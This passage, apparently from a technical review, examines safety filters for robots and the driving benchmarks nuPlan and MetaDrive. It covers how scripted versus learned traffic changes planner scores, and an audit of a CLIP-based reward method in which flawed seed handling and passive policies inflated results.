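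The arm's policy might choose an action every 200 milliseconds, which is a long time when a hand is moving nearby. The filter therefore checks the arm's movement 25 times per action, or every 8 milliseconds in this example:

1. It calculates a failsafe movement that would bring the arm to a complete stop.
2. It combines the next small step of the intended movement with that failsafe stop.
3. It calculates the space that the arm and the person's body could each reach during this combined movement.
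4. If the arm would be safe throughout, it takes the small step. Otherwise it follows the last failsafe movement that passed the check.

In the default mode, the arm stops before contact. This would make a handover impossible, so a second mode lets the arm touch the person after slowing to 5 millimetres per second.

Unlike the robots in RWARE, the person makes no commitment to the robot, so the filter relies on measurements of the person's position and speed, and on limits to how people can move. This makes it more suitable for workplaces with people, but also more cautious, because the arm has to allow for movements the person probably won't make.

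Thumm and colleagues tested trained robot arms on six tasks. The arms could reach for targets and pick and place objects, and one method completed nearly 100% of the pick-and-place episodes. They did less well at lifting objects with a person and handing objects to the person, and no method learned to take an object from the person or stack objects with them. The researchers attribute the difficulty to complicated handling and human movement. The filter was on in all of these experiments, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty came from its stops.

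They also checked whether the arm had memorised the recordings. For the lifting task, they trained it on seven recordings and tested it on two others, repeating this with five different splits. Performance was only slightly lower on the new recordings. This is encouraging, but the people in the new recordings were doing the same task and could not flinch or step back when the arm moved.

### Safe but stuck

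A filter can prevent nearly all collisions and still leave the robots unable to do their jobs. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, measured this effect in six simulated navigation tasks, each with three agents and a few obstacles. Their safety controller is a fixed formula that adjusts each agent's proposed movement. For an agent and a nearby agent or obstacle, the constraint is:

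(r + δ)² − distance² ≤ 0, with δ = d0 + v²/(2a)

Here r is the safety radius, d0 is a fixed margin, v is the closing speed of the two agents, and a is their combined braking deceleration. The last term is the braking distance. At a closing speed of 2 m/s and a combined deceleration of 4 m/s², it adds half a metre to the required gap.

The controller tracks the slack, which is the amount by which the left side is below zero. It allows only movements that keep the slack from becoming negative, and it makes the slack shrink more slowly as less remains. An agent can therefore approach the limit and move along it, but should not cross it.

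Guo and colleagues first sent the agents straight towards their goals without the controller, then with it, and finally added a trained planner that gives each agent a series of short-range targets. In the table, "safe" is the share of agents that stayed safe throughout, and "success" is the share that stayed safe and reached their goals.

| Task | Success without controller | Safe with controller | Success with controller | Success with controller and planner |
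|---|---|---|---|---|
| LidarSpread | 32% | 97.6% | 49% | 87% |
| LidarTarget | 60% | 98.8% | 71% | 72% |
| LidarLine | 33% | 96.9% | 48% | 86% |
| LidarBicycle | 59% | 97.2% | 55% | 65% |
| LinearDrone | 40% | 99.6% | 43% | 94% |
| CrazyFlie | 74% | 98.6% | 95% | 99% |

With the controller alone, more than 96% of agents stayed safe in every task, but in five of the six tasks between 28% and 57% of agents stayed safe without reaching their goals. Guo and colleagues report that agents often got stuck or took poor routes. For example, two robots that meet head-on in a corridor can get stuck because both try to go straight ahead and the controller removes the forward part of each movement. In LidarBicycle, the controller raised the share of agents that stayed safe from 61% to 97%, but slightly fewer agents reached their goals.

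The trained planner mostly solved this problem in LinearDrone, where success rose by 51 percentage points, but made almost no difference in LidarTarget. Safety barely changed, since the same fixed controller handled it in both cases.

The safe share fell short of 100% even though the controller has a mathematical proof of safety. The proof assumes continuous time, while the simulator moves in steps. Each agent also considers only its nearest neighbours and cannot see everything around it.

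### What a count of zero means

Suppose a hospital is choosing between three delivery robots that all had zero collisions in simulation. The first has a policy that keeps it clear of other robots without help. The second has an unsafe policy, but a filter stops the robot before it collides. The third has an equally unsafe policy, but its simulator prevented two robots from occupying the same space.

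In the real basement, the robot with the careful policy should remain safe as long as traffic resembles that in its simulation. The robot with the filter stays protected if its sensors can measure the positions and speeds that the simulator provided, though it may stand still for much of the day. The robot trained in the collision-free simulator has no protection, because the rule that kept it safe existed only in the simulator.

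Researchers can tell these cases apart by counting how often the filter or the simulator blocks a move and by rerunning the policy with blocking turned off.

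## Experiments that replace the scripted agents

The hospital could test whether its delivery robot depends on the older machines stopping at one metre by keeping the trained robot and the floor plan, and replacing the older machines with ones that behave differently. Researchers have done the equivalent with cars in nuPlan, the driving benchmark built on recorded street scenes. They run finished planners from the same recorded starting moments, but change the program that drives the surrounding cars. Then they check whether the planners' scores or ranking change.

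A general fall in scores is a problem for anyone who uses a score to measure safety, but not for a researcher who only wants to pick the better of two planners, as long as the better one still scores higher.

### Traffic predicted like text

*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) replaced nuPlan's Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) cars with the learned traffic agents from *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024). SMART picks each vehicle's next half-second of movement from a fixed vocabulary of short movements (1,024 in the nuPlan version), much as a language model repeatedly picks the next piece of text. It bases the choice on the vehicle's own recent movements, the road layout and, unlike the IDM, other road users within 50 metres in any lane.

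During training, SMART learns to give a high probability to the movement that the recorded driver made. Wu and colleagues point out that each choice is slightly wrong and the errors add up, so a simulated car can drift into positions that no recorded driver was ever in, where it may crash or leave the road. To teach the model to recover, they sometimes replace the recorded movement in the training data with a similar one and let the recording continue from the slightly wrong position.

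Hagedorn and colleagues trained a version of SMART with 7 million parameters on 150,000 nuPlan scenes. In their simulations, every SMART car chooses a new movement twice a second and always takes the most probable one. This makes the tests repeatable, but unlikely behaviour, such as a driver failing to look, will rarely appear. A SMART car can also take up to half a second to start responding to a cut-in, because it first completes its current movement, whereas an IDM car responds almost at once. At 15 m/s, a car travels 7.5 metres in half a second.

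### Scores fell, but the order mostly held

The table gives closed-loop scores out of 100 on two sets of scenes. Val14 has 1,090 usable scenes of 14 types. Test14-Hard has 280, chosen because PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, did badly on them. Hagedorn and colleagues count 14 planners, including a replay of the human driver's recorded path that does not react to other cars. "Imitation" planners learned to copy recorded drivers, and "hybrid" planners combine such learning with hand-written rules.

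| Planner | Type | Val14, IDM | Val14, SMART | Test14-Hard, IDM | Test14-Hard, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Hybrid | 93 | 89 | 76 | 72 |
| PLUTO | Hybrid | 87 | 84 | 76 | 69 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| GameFormer | Hybrid | 82 | 78 | 70 | 62 |
| IDM planner | Rules | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
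| PlanTF | Imitation | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 70 | 65 | 58 | 51 |
| DTPP | Hybrid | 64 | 62 | 47 | 47 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 56 | 50 | 43 | 41 |
| PDM-Open | Imitation | 55 | 53 | 37 | 38 |
| Urban Driver | Imitation | 51 | 43 | 41 | 38 |
| Replayed human | Recording | 80 | 76 | 69 | 64 |

On Val14, the scores of 12 of the 13 real planners fell, and the IDM planner's stayed the same. On Test14-Hard, 11 fell. The average drop was about four points on each set, so IDM traffic seems to inflate planners' scores.

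Hagedorn and colleagues also conclude that IDM traffic distorts rankings, but the table supports this only weakly. Of the 78 possible pairs among the 13 planners, only one changed order on Val14. GC-PGP was a point ahead of PDM-Open among IDM cars and three points behind it among SMART cars. Two pairs changed order on Test14-Hard. These counts use rounded scores and leave out ties.

Hagedorn and colleagues' comparison between types of planner is also fragile, because only two of the planners are purely rule-based. On Test14-Hard, the IDM planner lost seven points and PDM-Closed lost two, an average of 4.5, while the imitation planners lost an average of 2.8. They attribute the difference to fixed rules coping poorly with complicated encounters, but PDM-Closed lost less than the average imitation planner.

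PDM-Closed, which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) presented in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, is much more elaborate than the IDM planner. At each step, it considers 15 possible paths, which combine five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates four seconds of each path, assuming that everyone else keeps a constant speed and direction. It then scores the paths with a method that closely resembles nuPlan's own and takes the best one. Its results are high partly because it predicts the benchmark's scoring well.

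### Which points the planners lost

Hagedorn and colleagues also broke the Val14 scores down into their parts. Among SMART cars, 11 of the 13 planners made less progress along the route. The collision score got worse for eight planners, including all six imitation planners, but improved for the other five.

For instance, the IDM planner's collision score improved by 3.9 points when SMART cars replaced the IDM traffic. In IDM traffic, neither the planner nor the surrounding cars account for vehicles in the next lane, so both can respond too late when a vehicle changes lanes. SMART cars respond to the test car earlier and can make room for it.

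Scores in particular types of scene often changed much more than the overall averages did. Ten of the 13 planners scored higher in lane-change scenes when SMART cars replaced the IDM ones, although most gained less than five points. Many also improved in scenes that begin with a turn. The IDM planner gained 12 points in scenes that pass through a pick-up or drop-off area. But every planner scored lower in scenes where it had to stop behind another car, and 12 of the 13 scored lower in scenes where they started stationary in traffic.

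The losses were oddly consistent in these simple situations. One possible reason is that nuPlan measures progress against the distance the recorded human covered. If the simulated car in front sets off later than the recorded one did, a planner waiting behind it loses points however well it drives. Some of the lost points may therefore come from a mismatch between the new traffic and a score based on the recording.

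### CaRL among unfamiliar cars

CaRL is the only planner in the table trained by reinforcement learning, so it offers the most direct test of whether an agent learns to exploit scripted traffic. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (*CaRL*, 2025) trained it with PPO on 500 million simulated samples for nuPlan, and used a billion in a longer run. According to Hagedorn and colleagues, the surrounding cars during training were IDM agents.

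CaRL has no cost budget. At each step, the car earns the percentage of the route it has just completed, multiplied by factors below 1 for minor faults such as speeding. A collision ends the episode, so the car forfeits any further reward, and it also loses one point on a scale where the whole route is worth 100. In nuPlan, scenes last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early, so Jaeger and colleagues added a small bonus for every step the car survives.

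On Val14, CaRL's score fell from 93 among IDM cars to 90 among SMART cars, the highest score in both settings. Its collision score rose by 0.9 points, while its progress and time-to-collision scores fell by about three points each. An agent that relied heavily on instant braking should have done much worse. This is fairly good evidence that an agent trained among scripted cars can drive well among other kinds of cars, at least in ordinary scenes.

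nuPlan's collision score leaves out rear-end collisions, though, so any crashes in which a SMART car failed to stop after CaRL cut in would mostly go uncounted. The number of rear-end collisions in each kind of traffic would settle the question.

Hagedorn and colleagues found a much larger fall in dense traffic. They used 30 lane-change scenes from interPlan, ten at each level of density. InterPlan is a set of difficult scenes that its designers made by adding cars to real scenes.

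| Planner | Low, IDM | Low, SMART | Medium, IDM | Medium, SMART | High, IDM | High, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 63 | 69 | 38 | 49 | 66 | 29 |
| PDM-Closed | 61 | 62 | 62 | 54 | 62 | 46 |
| PlanTF | 50 | 34 | 41 | 37 | 74 | 42 |
| Diffusion Planner | 40 | 21 | 21 | 40 | 16 | 27 |
| PlanCNN | 46 | 56 | 68 | 12 | 61 | 0 |

At high density, CaRL's score fell from 66 among IDM cars to 29 among SMART cars. A crash scores zero and a nearly faultless scene scores close to 100, so a single scene can change the average by almost ten points, and about four more failures would produce the 37-point drop. CaRL's scores among IDM cars also went from 63 to 38 and back up to 66 as traffic got denser, which is hard to explain except as noise. Over all 30 scenes, CaRL averaged about 56 among IDM cars and 49 among SMART cars, a much smaller drop.

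Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that learned planners fail abruptly in such traffic, while rule-based ones fail more gradually. PDM-Closed does have the steadier scores in the table, but Dauner and colleagues note that it cannot change lanes, so it earned its 46 points in dense traffic by staying in its lane. That may be the right decision when there is no gap, but a benchmark for lane changes should report how many planners changed lanes.

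### A difference that IDM traffic concealed

*Driving is a Game* gives a clearer example of a ranking that depends on which model controls the other cars. Its planner, BIBeR, predicts how other drivers will respond to each path it could take. A simpler planner, SPDM, chooses from the same kind of candidate paths but assumes that other cars keep a constant speed. On the 30 lane-change scenes, SPDM scored higher than BIBeR among IDM cars (84.1 to 81.2) but lower among SMART cars (63.4 to 70.0).

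Predicting other drivers' responses is of little use if they respond only once a car is in their lane. BIBeR has a version for IDM traffic, built in anticipation of this problem, that first discards paths that would be unsafe if every other car kept a constant speed. It scored 84.5, slightly ahead of SPDM. A benchmark with one script can encourage designers to fit their planners to that script, even when they know it is unrealistic.

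BIBeR's advantage among SMART cars did not extend to routine driving, as it scored 87.4 on Val14 while SPDM scored 88.5. Its extra reasoning seems to help mainly when drivers have to negotiate for space.

### A second replacement with the opposite result

*nuPlan-R* replaces the IDM cars with cars controlled by a diffusion model. The model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the map and the cars' past movements, until plausible future movements remain. The simulator updates the scene ten times a second.

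On Test14-Hard, the Diffusion Planner's score rose from 68.83 among IDM cars to 75.70 among these learned cars. In the experiment by Hagedorn and colleagues, the same planner's score fell from 68 to 63 on that set. The two IDM scores are nearly identical, so the planner and the scenes are unlikely to explain the opposite results. The two kinds of learned traffic must differ in some way that affects the planner's score.

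An important difference is that only some of the cars in nuPlan-R react. The rest repeat their recorded movements. The simulator ranks the surrounding cars by an interaction score and gives the top few to the diffusion model:

interaction score = w1·exp(−d/D) + w2·|v|/vmax + w3·(1 − |cos θ|)

Here d is the distance to the test car, D is a distance threshold, v is the relative speed, vmax is the highest relative speed among the surrounding cars, and θ is the difference in heading. The three weights set how much each term counts.

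This formula can rank a car close behind the test car below one much farther away. Suppose all the weights are 1 and D is 20 metres. A car 10 metres behind the test car, travelling at the same speed in the same direction, gets exp(−0.5), or 0.61, from the distance term and nothing from the other two. A car 60 metres away, crossing at a right angle with the highest relative speed, gets 0.05 + 1 + 1, or 2.05. If enough cars are crossing ahead, the car behind will replay its recording and hit the test car when the test car brakes.

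The next table compares four kinds of traffic on Test14-Hard for the planners that have a score in each. The log-replay scores come from *Driving is a Game*. Its IDM scores for the four newer planners (the first four in the table) are within 1.3 points of those in nuPlan-R, so the two sets of results are reasonably comparable.

| Planner | Log replay | nuPlan-R | IDM | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
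| Diffusion Planner | 76 | 76 | 69 | 63 |
| PlanTF | 70 | 73 | 60 | 58 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 66 | 67 | 76 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | 65 | 67 | 75 | 74 |
| Urban Driver | 50 | 56 | 49 | 38 |
| GC-PGP | 43 | 46 | 43 | 41 |

The six planners rank in the same order in nuPlan-R as in log replay, and each one's nuPlan-R score is closer to its log-replay score than to its IDM score. On Test14-Random, a set of randomly chosen scenes, five of seven planners scored within 0.8 points of their log-replay result. For example, the IDM planner scored 70.75 in nuPlan-R, and *MDG* (2025), which describes another learned traffic model, reports a log-replay score of 70.39.

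The replayed human's results support the same conclusion. In tests by Jaeger and colleagues on Val14, its collision score fell from 98.8 to 85.6 among IDM cars, although it still completed 99% of the route. The score fell because the other cars were no longer where they had been in the recording, and a replay cannot steer around them. The replayed human's score therefore roughly indicates how far the traffic has departed from the recording. On Test14-Random, it rose from 75.86 among IDM cars to 94.25 in nuPlan-R. On Val14, it fell from 80 to 76 when SMART cars replaced the IDM ones.

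It seems likely that nuPlan-R's traffic stays close to the recording and that this explains most of the disagreement between the two experiments. Neither team tested this by measuring how scores change as simulated traffic departs from the recording. The replayed human's high score could also mean that the reactive cars are good at avoiding the human's car.

### Whether recorded traffic favours imitators

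Planners that copy humans would plausibly do well in such traffic because the recorded drivers made room for a particular human driver at a particular moment. A planner that follows nearly the same path at nearly the same time will find the same gaps, while one that waits two seconds longer may find them closed. Imitation planners also learned from scenes in which the surrounding cars moved as recorded.

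The newer imitation planners fit this explanation. The Diffusion Planner scored 5 points higher in nuPlan-R than with IDM traffic on Test14-Random and 7 points higher on Test14-Hard, while PlanTF scored 6 and 13 points higher. Jaeger and colleagues also found that planners trained by imitation had trouble adapting when IDM traffic replaced log replay. On Val14, PlanTF dropped from 84.6 to 76.1 and the Diffusion Planner from 89.6 to 82.7, while CaRL lost less than a point.

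Traffic that stays close to the recording may help planners that already copy humans well, but this does not explain every gain in nuPlan-R. Urban Driver and GC-PGP, two older planners that imitate human driving, score about the same in log replay as among IDM cars on Test14-Hard, yet both improved in nuPlan-R. The score of RasterModel, another learned planner, fell slightly on both sets of scenes.

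The rule-based planners' losses may simply reflect how the Test14-Hard scenes were chosen. The set consists of scenes that PDM-Closed handled badly. On that set, PDM-Closed scores ten points lower in log replay than among IDM cars, but on Val14 it scores 93 in both. This suggests that the designers used log replay to pick the scenes. If so, PDM-Closed will score lowest on the set in traffic that resembles log replay, because the set contains the encounters in which it failed. On Test14-Random, switching from IDM to nuPlan-R traffic lowered its score by only one point.

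The *nuPlan-R* paper interprets its results as evidence that realistic traffic brings out the strengths of learned planners. That may be true, but closeness to the recording could also explain the results. To separate the two, researchers could run nuPlan-R with the diffusion model controlling 2, 5, 10 and then all of the surrounding cars. If the imitators' advantage shrank as more cars reacted, the replayed cars would be the likely source of that advantage. Running SMART on the same selected cars would be another useful check.

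nuPlan-R also adds a success rate, which counts the scenes with a score above zero. On Test14-Random, PDM-Closed succeeded in 95.4% of scenes and the Diffusion Planner in 93.6%. On Test14-Hard, PDM-Closed succeeded in 80.9% and the Diffusion Planner in 84.2%. So even in traffic that seems to suit the Diffusion Planner, the rule-based planner had slightly fewer complete failures in ordinary scenes.

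### How realistic the new traffic is

Both teams measured realism, mostly by comparing simulated cars with recorded ones. Hagedorn and colleagues report that SMART cars were an average of 0.75 metres from their recorded positions over eight seconds, while IDM cars were 9.6 metres away. A simulated car can be far from its recorded position and still be realistic, because a driver who turned left could just as well have gone straight on. They therefore also give scores, with a maximum of 1, from a Waymo challenge that rewards plausible movement instead of exact copying.

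| Waymo challenge measure | IDM | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and acceleration | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Interaction with other road users | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Keeping to the road | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Overall realism | 0.62 | 0.76 |

SMART leads overall mostly because its cars keep to the road better. Its advantage in interaction, which matters most for testing a planner, is much smaller, and it has no advantage in speed and acceleration.

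These figures also come from a version of SMART that learned from Waymo's recordings, whereas the cars in the nuPlan experiments learned from nuPlan's. Wu and colleagues tested the model on unfamiliar data. A version trained only on nuPlan scored 0.72 in the Waymo challenge, compared with 0.76 for the version trained on Waymo data, and its best predictions were almost twice as far from the recorded paths. The drop in the overall score is modest, but learned traffic may therefore be less realistic in a city without recorded training data.

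The measurements for nuPlan-R come from eight-second simulations on Test14-Hard, with the Diffusion Planner driving the test car. nuPlan-R is based on the diffusion model Nexus and adds the selection of cars and a final smoothing of their paths.

| Measure | Recording | IDM | Nexus | nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from recorded times to collision (×100) | – | 6.15 | 1.80 | 1.49 |
| Variety of movements | 0.988 | 0.841 | 0.975 | 0.987 |
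| Cars that left the road | 4.36% | 0% | 5.53% | 4.79% |
| Collisions between surrounding cars | 0.40% | 0.17% | 0.42% | 0.44% |
| Collisions with the test car | 1.53% | 2.33% | 1.75% | 1.45% |

The first measure compares how often cars in the simulation and in the recording come within various times of a collision. IDM cars keep their distance too consistently, and nuPlan-R is about four times closer to the real pattern. Cars that replay their recordings resemble them, so the selection of cars could make the simulation look more realistic than the diffusion model is. But Nexus has nearly the same results, so most of the improvement must come from the diffusion model.

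A recording cannot show how other drivers would have responded if the recorded driver had acted differently. If a planner cuts in where that driver waited, researchers have no real response to compare with the simulated one. Learned agents might respond to the cut-in better than IDM cars do, because their training data includes other cut-ins. But realism scores based on ordinary driving are weak evidence of how realistic the agents are in dangerous situations, which a safety benchmark most needs to simulate.

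### Training on empty roads

In *TorchDriveEnv* (2024), Lavington, Zhang and colleagues varied the traffic during training instead. They trained driving policies with four standard reinforcement learning methods, on empty roads in one condition and among reactive cars with learned behavior in the other. They then tested the policies on new scenes, including a roundabout and a road partly blocked by a parked car.

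Policies trained on empty roads did badly in traffic, while those trained in traffic did reasonably well in both settings. The results are averaged over four seeds, with ten test episodes per seed. Even the best methods still crashed or left the road fairly often, although doing so ended the episode.

An agent that has never encountered another car predictably fails to avoid one. The experiment confirms that training needs some moving traffic, but it doesn't show whether the other cars need learned policies or whether scripted ones would be enough.

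A better test would be to train one group of policies among IDM cars and another among learned cars, then test both groups in both kinds of traffic. CaRL's results cover only part of this comparison. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest training CaRL among SMART cars, which would provide much of the rest. If the new version did better in both kinds of traffic, designers would have a strong reason to replace scripted cars in training as well as in testing.

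### The case for keeping scripts

Learned agents also make mistakes, so replacing a script with a trained model does not by itself make traffic realistic. In the nuPlan-R measurements, the diffusion cars left the road far more often than IDM cars did and collided with one another more than twice as often. Recorded cars had similar rates, so this behavior may be faithful to the data. However, some of the recorded incidents are probably errors in the map or in vehicle tracking, which a learned agent can reproduce along with real driving. An older type of diffusion model in the same comparison, which did not update its plan as the scene changed, hit the test car in 8.9% of cases.

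Learned agents are also less transparent than scripts, so a crash with one is harder to diagnose. Computing time is a smaller problem, at least for testing. Wu and colleagues report that SMART averages less than 10 milliseconds per decision, and a 15-second scene needs only 30 decisions. Training needs far more. If each of CaRL's 500 million training samples represented a tenth of a second of driving, SMART would have to make 100 million decisions. At 10 milliseconds each, they would take more than 11 days if run one after another, plus the time needed to train the planner. Running many scenes in parallel would shorten the wait.

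A stronger argument for scripts is that they already separate weak planners from strong ones. In the 2023 tests by Dauner and colleagues, Urban Driver scored 50 among IDM cars, GC-PGP 55, PlanCNN 72, the IDM planner 77 and PDM-Closed 92. Two years later, Hagedorn and colleagues found the same order among SMART cars, with scores of 43, 50, 65, 77 and 89. A developer discarding the weakest planners would have made the same choices with either test.

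Scripts are less reliable for comparing good planners that differ in how they deal with other drivers, as BIBeR and SPDM do. Dauner and colleagues, whose planner did very well among IDM cars, described that traffic as unrealistically passive and called for a better replacement. A sensible procedure would be to test planners first in IDM traffic, which takes little compute, and then run those that pass among at least two kinds of learned traffic. The Diffusion Planner's scores under SMART and nuPlan-R differ by 13 points on the same set of scenes, so a single learned model is not yet a safe substitute for a script.

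## Audits of seeds, baselines and scoring rules

A benchmark score can mislead even when every method is tested in the same kind of traffic. The test maps may overlap with the training maps, the competing method may have worse settings, or the scoring formula may reward a car for stopping. Several researchers have checked driving benchmarks for such problems, and the most detailed check led two of them to overturn much of their own earlier work.

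### One method, two papers

In most driving benchmarks, the cost stays at zero until contact, so a learning agent gets no warning of a crash. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tried to provide a warning with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. During training, CLIP compares pictures of the simulated car with sentences about safe driving and about imminent crashes. A match with the safe sentences adds a small bonus to the reward, and a match with the crash sentences is supposed to raise λ, PPO-Lagrangian's penalty weight on cost. A "confidence gate" shrinks the bonus when CLIP hardly distinguishes between the two sets of sentences.

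That paper, from June 2026, reported that the danger signal rose several steps before a collision. It also reported that catastrophic episodes, those with a cost above four times the budget, fell from 41% to 26% on the middle of three MetaDrive levels.

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (September 2026), by the same two researchers, reaches nearly the opposite conclusions about the same method, using many of the same training runs. For example, both papers report a cost of 269.2 for unconstrained PPO on the hardest race track.

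For the September paper, Tetteh and Fleming tested whether CLIP's scores were higher on steps that led to a collision within the next 1 to 40 steps. They used a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect warning. All 96 results fell between 0.149 and 0.497, so the scores tended to be lower before a collision. They ran this test only on the race track, not on MetaDrive.

The danger signal also had almost no effect on λ. The program adds the signal to the gap between average cost and the budget. The median size of that gap was 15.2, while the signal never contributed more than 0.005. Any real benefit must therefore have come from the reward bonus.

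### Fewer crashes and less driving

The September tests used three MetaDrive levels and a task from Bullet-Safety-Gym. The MetaDrive levels had 3, 5 and 7 blocks of road, with increasingly dense traffic. In the Bullet-Safety-Gym task, a car has to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives the share of catastrophic episodes.

| Test | PPO-Lagrangian | With CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in points |
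|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The improvement on Medium had disappeared, and the new method now appeared to do worse on Easy and better on Hard. The Easy result is uncertain because each method had only three training seeds there, although the new method did worse with all three.

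The result on Hard looks more reliable, with ten seeds per method and an improvement in nine of them. But 28.6% of the new method's episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. In those episodes the car probably drove very little. For comparison, the best agents in MetaDrive's original safety experiments averaged returns above 320, though on other maps.

Each method had 500 test episodes on Hard. Without these passive episodes, PPO-Lagrangian had 158 catastrophes in 474 episodes (33.3%) and the new method had 97 in 357 (27.2%). The improvement shrinks from 12.2 percentage points to 6.1, so about half of it may come from cars that barely drove. This correction is rough, because some of the passive episodes might have been safe even if the car had driven normally.

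The average return was mostly a second count of collisions, with little information about how far the car got. Return and cost had a correlation of −0.995 across the 36 trained policies, and on all three levels the two methods' returns differed by between 4 and 5.5 points for each unit of difference in cost. The rise in average return from −653 to −468 on Hard therefore does not settle whether the driving improved.

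The bonus may have encouraged the car to be passive. CLIP gave fairly high safety scores to almost every picture, so the car could collect up to about 62 points over a full 1,000-step episode whatever it did. If the episode ends when the car arrives, as it normally does in MetaDrive, the car also stops collecting these points. Tetteh and Fleming did not test this explanation, and it cannot be complete because the passive episodes came mostly from two of the ten training seeds.

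### How new test seeds returned training maps

A common way to test on unfamiliar maps is to use seeds that did not appear in training. In MetaDrive, this can fail without any error message, because the simulator converts a seed into a map as follows:

1. The researcher sets the size of the scenario pool, say 100, which gives maps numbered 0 to 99.
2. The researcher requests a map with a seed, say 10,007.
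3. The simulator divides the seed by the pool size and keeps the remainder, which is 7.
4. It loads map 7, which is also in the training pool.

Tetteh and Fleming found this problem while working on their June paper. Their test seeds ran from 10,000 to 10,019, and the default pool of 100 turned them into maps 0 to 19. They enlarged the pool to 10,000, which they said gave genuinely unseen maps.

But 10,000 divided by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of 0, so the same test seeds still returned maps 0 to 19, which were still in the agents' training pool. In September, Tetteh and Fleming acknowledged that every test map came from the training pool, so their results do not measure performance on new maps.

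The larger pool probably reduced the overlap. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a training run of a million steps has at least 1,000 episodes. If each episode draws its map at random, a given map in a pool of 100 is almost certain to come up. In a pool of 10,000, the chance that a given map comes up is about 10% with 1,000 episodes and 33% with 4,000. Nobody recorded which maps the agents trained on, so the actual overlap is unknown.

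The two papers also give different pools for the June figures. The June paper reports the fall from 41% to 26% for the pool of 10,000, while the September paper lists both figures under the pool of 100.

Two tests on the same map can differ because MetaDrive may generate new traffic at the start of each episode, regardless of the map's seed. One method might be tested at an empty junction and another at the same junction with a queue of vehicles. The simulator also carries over some internal state between consecutive episodes, so the result of one episode can depend on those before it.

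For the September tests, Tetteh and Fleming fixed the traffic and started a new simulator for every episode. When they repeated five episodes this way, the returns, costs and lengths were identical. Bullet-Safety-Gym doesn't reproduce a starting position from a seed, so they ran 200 episodes per policy there to average out chance differences.

The September tests also used newly trained policies and 50 episodes per policy, up from 20, so it is unclear which of these changes removed the improvement on Medium.

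### Training the same method again

Some of the disagreement could be chance variation in training. Tetteh and Fleming have an unusually good estimate of that variation because they accidentally repeated their MetaDrive training. They trained a second set of policies to test a different setting for the confidence gate, but the setting never took effect.

The share of catastrophic episodes differed between the two sets by 7.5 percentage points on Easy, 6.8 on Medium and 8.2 on Hard. On Hard, the repeat's share was 27.6%, only 4 points below PPO-Lagrangian's.

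Both sets used four of the same training seeds on Hard, yet the difference for those seeds was even larger, at 11.5 points. The published figures imply a rate of 23.0% in the original set and 34.5% in the repeat. PPO-Lagrangian averaged 30.5% with the same four seeds, so the new method beat it in only one of the two sets.

Setting the seed evidently does not make a training run fully reproducible. MetaDrive's random traffic may be part of the reason, but reruns on the race track also diverged. In four of five race-track pairs, one run's cost was more than twice the other's at some point in training.

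A researcher who stops at a few seeds can easily overstate a new method's advantage. On Hard, the new method's advantage was 18.7 points with the first three seeds and 12.2 with all ten. Catastrophe rates for individual PPO-Lagrangian policies ranged from 14% to 60%.

The June paper's interval for Medium, −26 to −5 points, was based on 100 test episodes per method. Those episodes came from only five trained policies, and episodes from the same policy tend to be similar. For the September intervals, Tetteh and Fleming resampled whole training runs, which accounts for differences between policies.

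Whether an agent meets its cost budget can also depend on when the cost is measured. On the race track, one version of PPO-Lagrangian had an average training cost of 20.9 in its last batch of episodes, within the budget of 25, but 41.4 over its last ten batches.

### A race that no car finished

FormulaOne is a race-track environment in Safety-Gymnasium. A car has to reach seven goals in order, and the hardest level has 200 barriers, placed most densely near the goals. Only the car moves, so the results cannot show how an agent deals with scripted traffic, but they show how a low cost can be misleading.

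In June, Tetteh and Fleming reported that theirs was the only method that stayed within the budget while earning a substantial return. It averaged 31.8 points in training, including the bonus from CLIP, while the ordinary constrained methods earned almost nothing. When Tetteh and Fleming tested the same policies without the bonus, the return was 0.06, on a scale where reaching a single goal is worth 10.

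A version without the confidence gate shows how this happened. CLIP's average safety score was about 0.635 per step, and the program multiplied it by 0.1. Over 1,000 steps, that added up to about 63.5 points, nearly all of the recorded return of 63.8.

None of the policies reached the first goal in any of 1,000 test episodes. The next table gives averages for the six methods in that test. Distance is the length of the car's path, and progress is how much closer the car came to the goal, both in the simulator's units.

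| Method | Distance | Progress | Cost | Cost per unit of distance | Cost per unit of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.69 | 2.29 | 342 | 60 | 149 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.47 | 1.05 | 86 | 25 | 82 |
| CPO | 2.23 | 0.53 | 39 | 17 | 73 |
| CLIP bonus only | 1.91 | 0.57 | 22 | 11 | 38 |
| CLIP bonus and λ term | 2.14 | 0.55 | 23 | 11 | 41 |
| CLIP bonus, λ term and gate | 2.31 | 0.40 | 16 | 7 | 40 |

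Methods that drove farther had higher costs, with a correlation of 0.98 across the six methods' averages. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that low cost here largely reflects less movement. But PPO and PPO-Lagrangian account for much of that correlation, and the other four methods drove similar distances at quite different costs. Across individual episodes, the correlation was only 0.38.

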